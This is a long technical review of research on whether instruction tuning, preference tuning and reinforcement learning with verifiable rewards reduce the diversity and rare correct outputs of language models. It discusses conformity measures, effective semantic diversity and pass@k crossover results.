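The census measures how closely a model's answers conform to those of other models. A model's score is the average surprisal of its answers. The surprisal of an answer is −log₂ of its share among all other models' answers, with a small adjustment for words that no other model used. When the task is to name a tree, "oak" scores about 0.07 bits, and an answer that makes up 1 per cent of the other models' answers scores 6.6 bits. Models that give more varied answers tend to score higher.

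Model averages ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen became more conformist from release to release. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several models became less conformist. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, no clear trend remained across the six main developers.

### How much of this comes from tuning

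NoveltyBench and the main Hivemind results cover only tuned models. Jiang and colleagues leave pretrained models to future work and say that their analysis can't identify the cause, which could as easily be shared training data as tuning. Evidence about the cause has to come from elsewhere, including another part of their study.

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. They compared these judgments with scores from six reward models, which are used to guide tuning, and from four language models acting as judges, as well as with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the text. The scores matched human ratings less closely when people had rated answers about equally and when people disagreed.

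Some of this drop was bound to happen, because removing the answers that differ most leaves mostly noise, which tends to weaken any correlation. The result is still relevant because reward models gave clearly different scores to answers that people on average liked about equally, and training with a weak KL penalty would magnify such gaps. Jiang and colleagues didn't train any models to test this.

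Parikh ran the census prompts on open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of training. These are the results for the largest, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters:

| Stage | Surprisal (bits) | Answers matching other models' favourite | Entropy of its own answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.88 | 23% | 3.19 |
| After SFT | 2.44 | 54% | 1.35 |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 58% | 1.15 |
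| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 1.09 |

SFT was by far the largest step, as it was in the two smaller open models with intermediate checkpoints. But a pretrained model asked to name a tree may not name one at all, so part of the change is learning to answer. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities the model gave to the roughly six most popular answers in each category. The pretrained model already ranked the other models' favourite first in 68 per cent of categories, where chance would give 17 per cent. SFT left that figure unchanged but raised the favourite's share of the probability among those answers from 44 to 58 per cent.

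On this evidence, the preference for oak comes largely from pretraining, and tuning strengthens it. The effect of tuning looks much smaller than in the table, since the less popular of the six answers kept three quarters of their combined share. The calculation leaves out answers below the top six, which are the relevant ones in a search for rare outputs.

Some favourite answers seem to come from tuning. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts to pick a word. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14 per cent, but later training stages reduced its share to 2 per cent. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million SFT examples, and some of those 395 come from a simulated tool for generating random words.

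Qiu and colleagues measured the average embedding distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open models with published checkpoints. It fell from 0.25 after SFT to 0.17 after DPO and 0.16 after reinforcement learning. Sentence matching and shared wording showed the same trend. Later stages of tuning can therefore bring separately trained models closer together, at least in this pair. Qiu and colleagues did not directly compare the tuned models with their pretrained versions, because those needed example answers in their prompts.

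Settings that an operator could change also account for some of the narrowness in tests of released models. For 25 models in the census, users can switch off the step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. With reasoning off, average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits at the default settings to 2.10 bits, and 22 of the 25 models became less conventional.

Two DeepSeek models show how much later training can raise or lower the variety of a model's answers. Both descend from one pretrained model, but v3.2 went through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. The older model, v3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories and had a surprisal of 1.61 bits. v3.2 did so in only 7 categories and had a surprisal of 3.23 bits, the third highest of all 105 models. When Parikh requested the least random sampling, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03 bits, so the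 newer model's most likely answers had changed less than how often it gave other ones.

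## Diversity among outputs that pass a quality bar

Most of the diversity losses described so far were measured across good and bad answers together, so a pretrained model's mistakes and off-topic text also raised its diversity score. To isolate the good answers, researchers have to set a quality bar and measure diversity only among the answers that clear it. The result depends heavily on where they set the bar, and also on whether they count a model's distinct good answers or measure how much its good answers differ from each other.

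### Programs that run and do different things

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, use "effective semantic diversity" to mean the variety among acceptable answers. They measured it mainly on computer programs, because a machine can check whether a program works and whether two programs do the same thing.

The study used 108 competitive programming problems with the goal removed from each. The prompt describes the input, gives an example and names a function, but leaves open what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and produces some output. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test input, even if their code differs. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32, so a model that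 writes 20 valid programs doing eight different things scores 8/32, or 0.25.

Stories can't be tested by running them, as code can, so Shypula and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, using 100 writing prompts. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity. Two stories rated 0.8 and 0.5 for quality and 0.6 for similarity would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.16.

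The team compared pretrained Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with tuned versions of them, including the Tülu models, which other researchers had built. The table gives effect sizes, which are the differences between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. Raw diversity is measured without regard to the quality of the outputs.

| Comparison | Raw, code | Effective, code | Raw, stories | Effective, stories |
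|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tuned against pretrained | −1.53 | +1.34 | −3.60 | +1.50 |
| DPO against SFT | −1.52 | +0.39 | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning against SFT | −2.29 | +2.49 | −4.67 | +2.76 |

Every comparison reverses when quality is taken into account. Tuned models look less varied than pretrained ones by the raw measure but more varied by the effective one, although DPO's gain over SFT on code could be due to chance. The results were similar when every program had to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers.

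The other half of the result points the opposite way. When Shypula and colleagues kept only the valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. The effect size was −1.31 for preference-tuned models as a whole and −3.12 for those trained with reinforcement learning. Both halves can be true, as some made-up round numbers show:

| | Valid programs out of 100 | Different valid programs | Different programs per valid one |
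|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Preference-tuned | 80 | 48 | 0.60 |

The preference-tuned model produces eight more distinct working programs from the same number of attempts because it fails less often, but a smaller share of its working programs are new.

The right comparison depends on how much effort a failed attempt wastes. For a user who reads every answer, failures waste time, so the preference-tuned model is better. If a computer can discard failures with almost no effort, it makes more sense to compare equal numbers of valid programs. In the example, the SFT model would produce about 80 valid programs in 160 attempts, and it would overtake the preference-tuned model if at least 49 of those programs were distinct.

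The count also doesn't show which programs remained. The 48 may not include all of the 40, and the missing ones could be the most interesting. In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as showing that preference-tuned models keep higher diversity among high-quality outputs. This is true of the total count but not of the comparison restricted to valid programs.

### The pairwise formula

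Shypula and colleagues used a different score when they compared only valid programs. The share of distinct programs falls as a sample grows, just as distinct-n falls as texts get longer, so a model with more valid programs would look more repetitive for that reason alone. They instead measured the share of pairs of programs that differ, which on average does not change with sample size.

As printed in the main text, the rule for a pair is:

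- 0 if both programs are invalid
- 0 if both are valid and do the same thing
- 1 otherwise

"Otherwise" includes a valid program paired with an invalid one. Suppose a model generates 32 programs, of which 16 are the same working program and 16 crash. Of the 496 possible pairs, 256 combine a working program with one that crashes, so the model scores 0.52 even though it produced only one distinct working program. A model whose 32 programs all work and split evenly between two ideas gets the same score. If the first model wrote its working program all 32 times, its score would fall to zero. As printed, the rule therefore gives a model that repeats one working program its highest score when about half its outputs fail.

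An appendix restates the rule so that a pair scores zero if either program is invalid, which fixes the problem and is presumably what the team meant. Neither headline result for code depends on which version of the rule is used, because Shypula and colleagues used the simple count for most of their experiments, and removing the invalid programs left no mixed pairs.

### Stories and brainstorming

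The evidence on stories is weaker, partly because the paper's raw scores don't fit its summary statistics well. These are the scores, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the Tülu 3 models built on it, when the prompt contained no examples:

| | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| After SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| After DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
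| After reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |

SFT doubled effective diversity because it nearly doubled quality while reducing variety only slightly. The later stages raised quality much further, but increased repetition cancelled all of that gain. Reinforcement learning beat SFT in only four of the nine matched comparisons in the raw table, which is hard to reconcile with an effect size of 2.76. Meta's own tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 6.0, below the pretrained model. It is safer to conclude that SFT usually helped on this measure and that the benefit of adding preference tuning is uncertain.

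Shypula and colleagues also ran a smaller brainstorming test, the closest of their tasks to a search for ideas, with ten prompts of their own. Tuned models again beat pretrained ones, with an effect size of 1.05. Preference-tuned models had no clear advantage over SFT models. The effect size was 0.15 on the weighted score and −0.02 on a stricter version that counts a pair only if it passes a threshold, and both differences could be due to chance.

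Larger models had somewhat higher effective diversity in this study, with effect sizes of 0.26 on code and 0.53 on stories, whereas Springer and colleagues found that larger tuned models wrote less varied stories. The effect on stories was much larger in pretrained models (3.35) than in tuned ones (0.42). Larger models also write better, so effective diversity can rise with size while raw variety falls. Small models produced more distinct programs per parameter, with the most efficient at around half a billion parameters. This matters to anyone generating many programs on a fixed budget, but the team tested it only at 32 attempts per task, and a small model may start repeating programs sooner.

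### How much of the Olmo 3 loss was good answers

Shypula and colleagues compared the diversity of valid programs only between types of tuned model, not between tuned and pretrained models. Karouzos and colleagues compared tuned models with pretrained ones on six Olmo 3 tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the average embedding distance among all 16 answers to a problem, then among only the correct ones. For example, if tuning cuts the first distance by 0.20 and the second by 0.15, three quarters of the loss persists among correct answers, and the remaining quarter reflects the removal of varied mistakes.

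The paper's text and its results table give different values for these shares. The values in the last column below are recalculated from the table's scores for the pretrained model and the finished tuned models.

| Task | Share persisting, per the text | Recalculated from the table |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (requests with checkable constraints) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% | 60–71% |
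| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

Averaging over different checkpoints might explain the smaller gaps. The figure for MBPP is further off, and 38 is 100 minus 62, so the text may mistakenly give the share of the loss due to removing errors. If so, most of the loss persisted among correct answers on every task except HumanEval.

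HumanEval is also the least reliable of the six. According to the paper's pass rates, the pretrained model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems, or about 23, at least once in 16 attempts. (The diversity table gives it an accuracy of 18 per cent, which doesn't fit those pass rates.) Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two per problem, so the comparison may rest on fewer than 23 problems. With so few correct answers, almost all of the pretrained model's variety on this test had to come from programs that failed.

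A milder version of this problem affects the other tasks. The pretrained model got 23 per cent of its geometry answers right, compared with 51 per cent for the finished Think model, so its correct answers probably came from easier problems on average. Easy problems tend to have one obvious solution. If that made the pretrained model's correct answers more alike than they would have been across the full set of problems, the true narrowing is larger than the table shows.

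The tasks also differ in how much variety there was to lose. On school mathematics there was little, since the pretrained model's correct answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7. Among answers that met IFEval's constraints, the score fell substantially, from 3.2 to between 2.1 and 2.3, but an answer can meet a format constraint and still be dull or wrong.

Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs on the two sets of programming problems. They broke each program into small pieces of syntax and checked how many pieces two programs share. On MBPP, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in the finished Instruct model and 0.59 in the finished Think model. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 in Instruct and fell only to 0.53 in Think. The paper's text makes the contrast look starker by comparing Think's score on HumanEval with an untuned-style score on MBPP,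 where programs differ more to begin with.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that those who call the loss harmful and those who call it quality control are both partly right, and that the balance depends on the task. Their results on mathematics and instructions point towards real narrowing. This narrowing is not necessarily harmful, since one correct method is enough to solve a school problem.

### Many short answers or one long one

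Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), make the strongest case that little of value disappears. They attribute most of the apparent loss to two changes. Tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful text, and one longer answer from a tuned model covers the useful content that a pretrained model spreads over several.

Lake and colleagues distinguish two ways of representing a range of views. Under distributional pluralism, a model asked whether a town should charge drivers argues for the charge in some answers and against it in others, in roughly the proportions found among people. Under Overton pluralism, each answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. To tell the two apart, they used a model to label answers as yes, no, both or neither. If a model's answers shift from a mixture of "yes" and "no" to consistently "both", they become more similar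 but still cover both sides.

The same thing can happen with ideas. Suppose a pretrained model suggests a congestion charge in one answer, bus lanes in another and payments to drivers in a third, while every answer from a tuned model lists all three. Any score that compares whole answers will show a collapse in diversity because the tuned model's answers are nearly identical, but the user has lost none of the ideas. The time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected are consistent with this, because many of the unusual images appeared only in answers that listed several.

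Lake and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether tuned models offer anything that pretrained ones can't. They gave pretrained models example exchanges and a two- or three-sentence summary of a tuned model's answer. The summary contained no direct quotations but enough information to write something similar. With this help, the pretrained models wrote answers about as close to the tuned model's as the tuned model's answers were to each other. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can express the same content. It is weaker evidence that the model would have found the content unaided, since the summary supplies it.

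A tuned model's ability to gather ideas into a list is only a limited defence of tuning. Listing works for suggestions that fit in a sentence, but nobody can merge five proofs into one proof or five novels into one novel. Lists are also finite, and common ideas are the most likely to be included. If a pretrained model suggests paying drivers once in a thousand answers, a modest sample of its answers will rarely include the idea, so the tuned model could cover everything in the sample and still have lost it.

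### Tasks where a good answer is an unpredictable one

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models on tasks where converging on a single answer doesn't help: picking random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing poems. Pretrained models did better than their tuned versions at all three. Tuned models picked 7 far too often, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and wrote pleasant but less original poems. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

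A test of individual answers would miss most of this, because seven is as good a random number as three and rock is a legal move. The problem is how often the model gives each answer. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even in the long run against any opponent, while one who always plays rock loses every round once the opponent notices. Effective semantic diversity would detect some of the loss, because it counts different valid answers, but a model that plays rock 90 per cent of the time and the other moves 5 per cent each can still get the maximum score if all three appear in the sample.

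The number and game tasks therefore show a real drawback of tuning, but not that it removed excellent outputs. The poems come closer to showing this. Readers who value pleasant writing would say that tuning improved the poems, while those who value originality would say it made them worse, so the conclusion depends on which quality the bar measures. A reward model trained on general preferences may well favour the pleasant poem.

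This is the main disagreement with Lake and colleagues, and it is narrower than it appears from the titles. Lake and colleagues consider the information a user gets from an answer, whereas West and Potts tested tasks where information isn't the goal. Tuning could preserve nearly all the useful facts in a model's answers about traffic policy and still make its poems worse. Searching through many candidates is often more like writing poems, because each candidate has to succeed on its own.

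### Novelty against the training data

In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with their training data, whereas all the measures so far compare a model's answers with each other. They asked models from OLMo, OLMo 2 and Pythia, three model families with published training data, to finish stories, write poems and think of creative uses for tools.

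An answer's originality is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training data. Since gibberish is highly original by this standard, the researchers combine originality with a quality score, using the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Novelty here is the harmonic mean of originality (the share of n-grams that are new) and quality, so it stays close to the lower of the two scores. If 80 per cent of the n-grams in a pretrained model's answer are new but its quality is 0.2, the answer's novelty is 0.32. A tuned model's answer with 60 per cent new n-grams and a quality of 0.7 has a novelty of 0.65, about twice as high even though the answer is less original.

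Padmakumar and colleagues found that tuning models and increasing their size each reliably raised novelty by improving quality. Moving from OLMo to OLMo 2 at the same size also raised novelty, but by increasing originality. Prompting for originality had a much smaller effect, and often made answers more original but lower in quality.

This result agrees with the one on programs and has similar limitations. It describes the average answer, so a model that gave the same highly novel story every time would score very well. It also measures new wording rather than new ideas, so a familiar plot in fresh sentences counts as original. The finding is good evidence that tuned models don't simply recite their training data, but it can't show whether they have lost their most unusual ideas.

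Combining the two scores also hides how loosely they are related. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks and scored quality, novelty and diversity separately. Novelty often had a weak or negative correlation with the other measures. The largest commercial and open models led smaller open ones by about 15 per cent in creative writing and in mathematics and code, but had no significant lead in divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a bottle. Hou and colleagues note that developers have done much less to train for divergent thinking. They didn't compare models before and after tuning, so the result is only weak evidence that raising quality doesn't raise novelty to match.

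### A passing grade and an excellent answer

The quality bars in these studies are mostly low. In the programming tasks, a function that squares its input and prints the result is valid, and Shypula and colleagues used that program as an example in some of their prompts. Clearing such a bar only requires avoiding mistakes, which is what tuning is best at. A model can get better at this while getting worse at producing excellent outputs.

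Suppose experts rate answers out of 100, and each model's ratings follow a bell curve. The pretrained model averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20. The tuned model is better on average and more consistent, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Quality bar | Pretrained answers above it | Tuned answers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 99% |
| 90 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 95 | 0.3% | 0.09% |

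With the bar at 50, the tuned model has more than three times as much good mass as the pretrained model. At 90 the two are level, and at 95 the pretrained model has more than three times as much. These curves are invented, and a tuned model with a higher average or a wider spread would have more good mass at every bar. But they show that a comparison at 50 doesn't settle which model has more at 95.

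None of these studies sets a quality bar high enough to isolate the best outputs. Karouzos and colleagues applied the strictest test, counting only correct final answers and programs that passed their tests. But a correct answer to a school problem need not be exceptional, and the mathematics check ignored the working. The story scores of Shypula and colleagues and the novelty scores of Padmakumar and colleagues give more credit for better work, but both studies average over all the answers, so a rare outstanding one hardly affects the result. For open-ended work, West and Potts come nearest to a high bar because they judged poems on originality, though they compared typical poems and not the best ones.

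To test for excellence, experts would have to set a bar that only about the best 1 per cent of a pretrained model's answers clear. Researchers would then count the different answers above it from both models. This would also need far more samples than the studies of programs and of Olmo 3, which drew 32 and 16 per prompt. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand answer at least once.

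## Rare correct answers found by sampling many times

Most studies of diversity sample too few answers to provide much evidence about rare ones. An answer with probability p appears at least once in k independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for the ten samples in NoveltyBench, 15 per cent for the 16 in the Olmo 3 study, 27 per cent for the 32 in the study of programs and 39 per cent for the 50 in the Hivemind paper. At any of these sample sizes, a researcher would probably not see the answer even if tuning had not removed it.

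The average distance between answers also barely changes when rare answers are lost. Suppose a model's ordinary answers to a prompt are 0.30 apart on average, and 1 per cent of its answers are unusual ones that lie 0.90 from everything else. About 2 per cent of pairs include an unusual answer, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.312. If tuning eliminates the unusual answers completely, the mean falls to 0.300, a drop that a slight change in the model's usual style could easily cause too.

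Pooling answers across many prompts can reveal a loss of unusual answers that no single prompt would show. A study with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts has 8,000 answers, and if each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being unusual, about 80 of them should be. A fall from 80 to ten after tuning would be unmistakable, but the count wouldn't show whether the missing 70 were insights or gibberish. Finding that out means checking thousands of answers, so most of the evidence on rare good outputs comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check them.

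### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Drawing k answers and looking gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k answers would contain none of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

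C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 out of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, there are 120 possible sets of three. Of these, 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. Putting the observed success rate of 20 per cent into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.49, and that shortcut is too low on average.

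A model can solve fewer problems than another with one attempt per problem but more with many attempts. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. The pretrained model solves each easy problem 40 per cent of the time and each hard one 2 per cent of the time. Tuning raises the success rate on easy problems to 80 per cent and cuts the rate on hard ones to 0.1 per cent.

| Attempts (k) | Pretrained | Tuned |
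|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The tuned model is nearly twice as likely to solve a problem on a single try, but the pretrained model overtakes it at the fifth attempt. With 256 attempts, the pretrained model solves almost every problem, while the tuned model solves less than a quarter of the hard ones, because tuning made its correct answers to them 20 times rarer.

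Pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that proves a theorem the same way every time therefore scores 100 per cent on that theorem, however many other proofs it has lost. This means pass@k can detect a loss of rare correct answers only on problems where every correct answer is rare. Even when all n attempts at a problem fail, the model may still solve it occasionally, because the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n, or 1.2 per cent for 256 attempts.

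### Pretrained models overtake RLVR models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set off the current dispute about RLVR. It compared four pretrained models, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that another team had trained by RLVR on mathematics, with no SFT in between. On six mathematics tests, the RLVR models did better with few attempts per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the largest pretrained model was about 9 per cent ahead of its RLVR version at 128 attempts. Two stronger RLVR models, Oat-Zero 7B and DAPO 32B, started nearly 30 per cent ahead but also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

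The pretrained models managed this even though their prompts had no example answers, which often led them to write nonsense or ignore the expected format. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in code and in mathematics problems with images. The starting models in those tests had already had some tuning, so the results show only what RLVR added or removed.

In the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. This resembles Kirk and colleagues' odd finding that larger penalties produced less varied summaries.

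Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing correct answers easier to sample and adds almost no new ones. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the pretrained model solved almost all the problems that the RLVR model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested the same idea on 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The pretrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. These problems were easy, though, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of either model.

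### Problems gained and lost

A model can gain ten problems and lose ten others while its pass@k score stays the same. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*, usually with thousands of attempts at each. They counted a problem as gained if only the RLVR model ever solved it, and as lost if only the model before RLVR did.

| RLVR model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
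|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, though some of both are due to chance. If two models each solve a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, and each gets 4,096 attempts, the problem has a 23 per cent chance of looking lost and the same chance of looking gained. Chance adds equally to both columns, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could explain 23 against 16.

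The losses are also small as a share of the problems the starting models could solve. ProRL lost about 7 per cent of the problems its predecessor had solved, the two 7-billion-parameter models lost 2 to 3 per cent, and the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1 per cent. The training recipes differed, so model size may not explain the differences in loss.

Results varied a lot between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded on 96 per cent of single attempts, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, and both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL's success rate rose from 28 per cent with one attempt to only 30 per cent with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 4 to 40 per cent.

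Wu and colleagues also looked at likelihoods, which don't depend on whether an answer happens to be sampled. They took reasoning that stronger models had written for the lost problems and measured how well each model predicted it, token by token. ProRL predicted it less well than its starting model did in every comparison. On olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved, ProRL was the better predictor. The gains and losses therefore seem to reflect real changes in probability, at least for solutions written in that style.

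### Why more training costs rare answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replicated the crossover with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialized in mathematics. These are their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, before and after training with GRPO:

| Attempts (k) | Pretrained | After GRPO |
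|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

The team marked a response correct if the correct boxed answer appeared anywhere in it. Stricter marking lowered the pretrained model's results on all four of the team's tests, so part of the improvement that other studies report at k = 1 is probably just better formatting.

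Their explanation starts from the small number of answers that RLVR samples for each problem, typically eight. If one is correct, the best guess at the success rate is 1/8, and a model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem therefore can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the favoured solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, which made up three quarters of the training, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

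*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of rare correct answers to borderline problems, which the model seldom gets right. On these problems, training can lock in a wrong approach before a rare correct one has appeared in any sample. Lochab and colleagues explained how common correct answers crowd out rare ones. By the first paper's account, wrong answers can also crowd out rare correct ones.

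### Lucky guesses

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. Pretrained models don't guess at random, but they sometimes reach a correct number through faulty reasoning.

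Their stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if the chain of thought, the reasoning written out before it, is also correct. The formula is the same except that c is the number of answers that pass both tests. Wen and colleagues had a small reasoning model judge each solution several times, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO 32B, its RLVR version. They saw the crossover again with ordinary pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 problems, which were published too late to be in Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining data.

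The judge's errors could explain the result if it rejected more of the pretrained model's sound reasoning because the writing was untidy. Accepting faulty reasoning can't explain it, because that would mostly help the pretrained model, which produces more faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read some of the models' reasoning themselves. Among the hardest school problems that each model solved, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

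The objection badly weakens the AIME results but affects the others less. Even on the stricter score, RLVR's advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23 (another competition set), and it had no advantage on Minerva. A program also can't easily pass a full set of unit tests by luck, so the crossover in code still holds.

### Whether RLVR can find new answers

Another objection is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Nvidia's ProRL method runs reinforcement learning for longer and periodically resets the reference model, so that the KL penalty stops pulling the model back to where it began. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and ended before real exploration could start.

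ProRL found some answers that its starting model never produced. Of the 48 problems it gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and its first version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. But ProRL lost more than three problems for each one it gained. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, so this analysis is unlikely to be biased against ProRL. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about pretrained models.

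Whether such answers are "new" depends partly on how the word is defined. With unrestricted sampling, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so a solution that appears after training may have gone from a probability of one in a million to one in ten. For anyone who can draw only a few thousand samples, that solution is effectively new, because they would have been very unlikely to find it before training.

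Chen and colleagues found that some problems the pretrained model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others were no longer solved. When the team trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the pretrained model's. The losses therefore come at least partly from the choice of training problems, not from RLVR itself.

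The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the task. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that it raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems lay at the edge of the model's ability. Ordinary mathematics does not meet the first condition, since pretraining covers it well. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the reverse of the usual crossover on one group of tool-using tasks, where the model trained by reinforcement learning started slightly behind and led by 4 points at 64 attempts. On factual questions, training made rare correct answers much easier to reach. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning stayed well ahead on these questions up to 64 attempts, though the gap narrowed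 towards 256.

Most of the evidence for a decline comes from Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, and the results on newer models are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points on Qwen3-14B while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, but on a test of 30 problems that would be a difference of one problem. *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed a trillion-parameter model through reinforcement learning without SFT. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The finding that has held up best on mathematics is that RLVR improves the chance of success in one attempt much more than in a thousand. With many attempts, the older, smaller models commonly do worse after RLVR than the pretrained model, but the model in the largest recent run did not.

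### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT can show a model correct answers it would never have sampled, which RLVR can't do directly. But SFT can also narrow the model to a single way of solving a problem. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked two small models through ten passes over 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. By the end, one of the models put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem, down to the sequence of arithmetic steps.

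Their analysis shows that the scores diverge because pass@k depends on how evenly a model's successes are spread across problems, as well as on how many there are. For example, two models can both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent on a pair of problems. A model that solves each problem half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent, while one that always solves the first and never the second has a pass@10 of 50 per cent.

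The effect was weaker in a larger model. When Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 114,000 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its diversity fell, but pass@16 and pass@32 kept rising, though more slowly. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its pretrained original at every k they tried.

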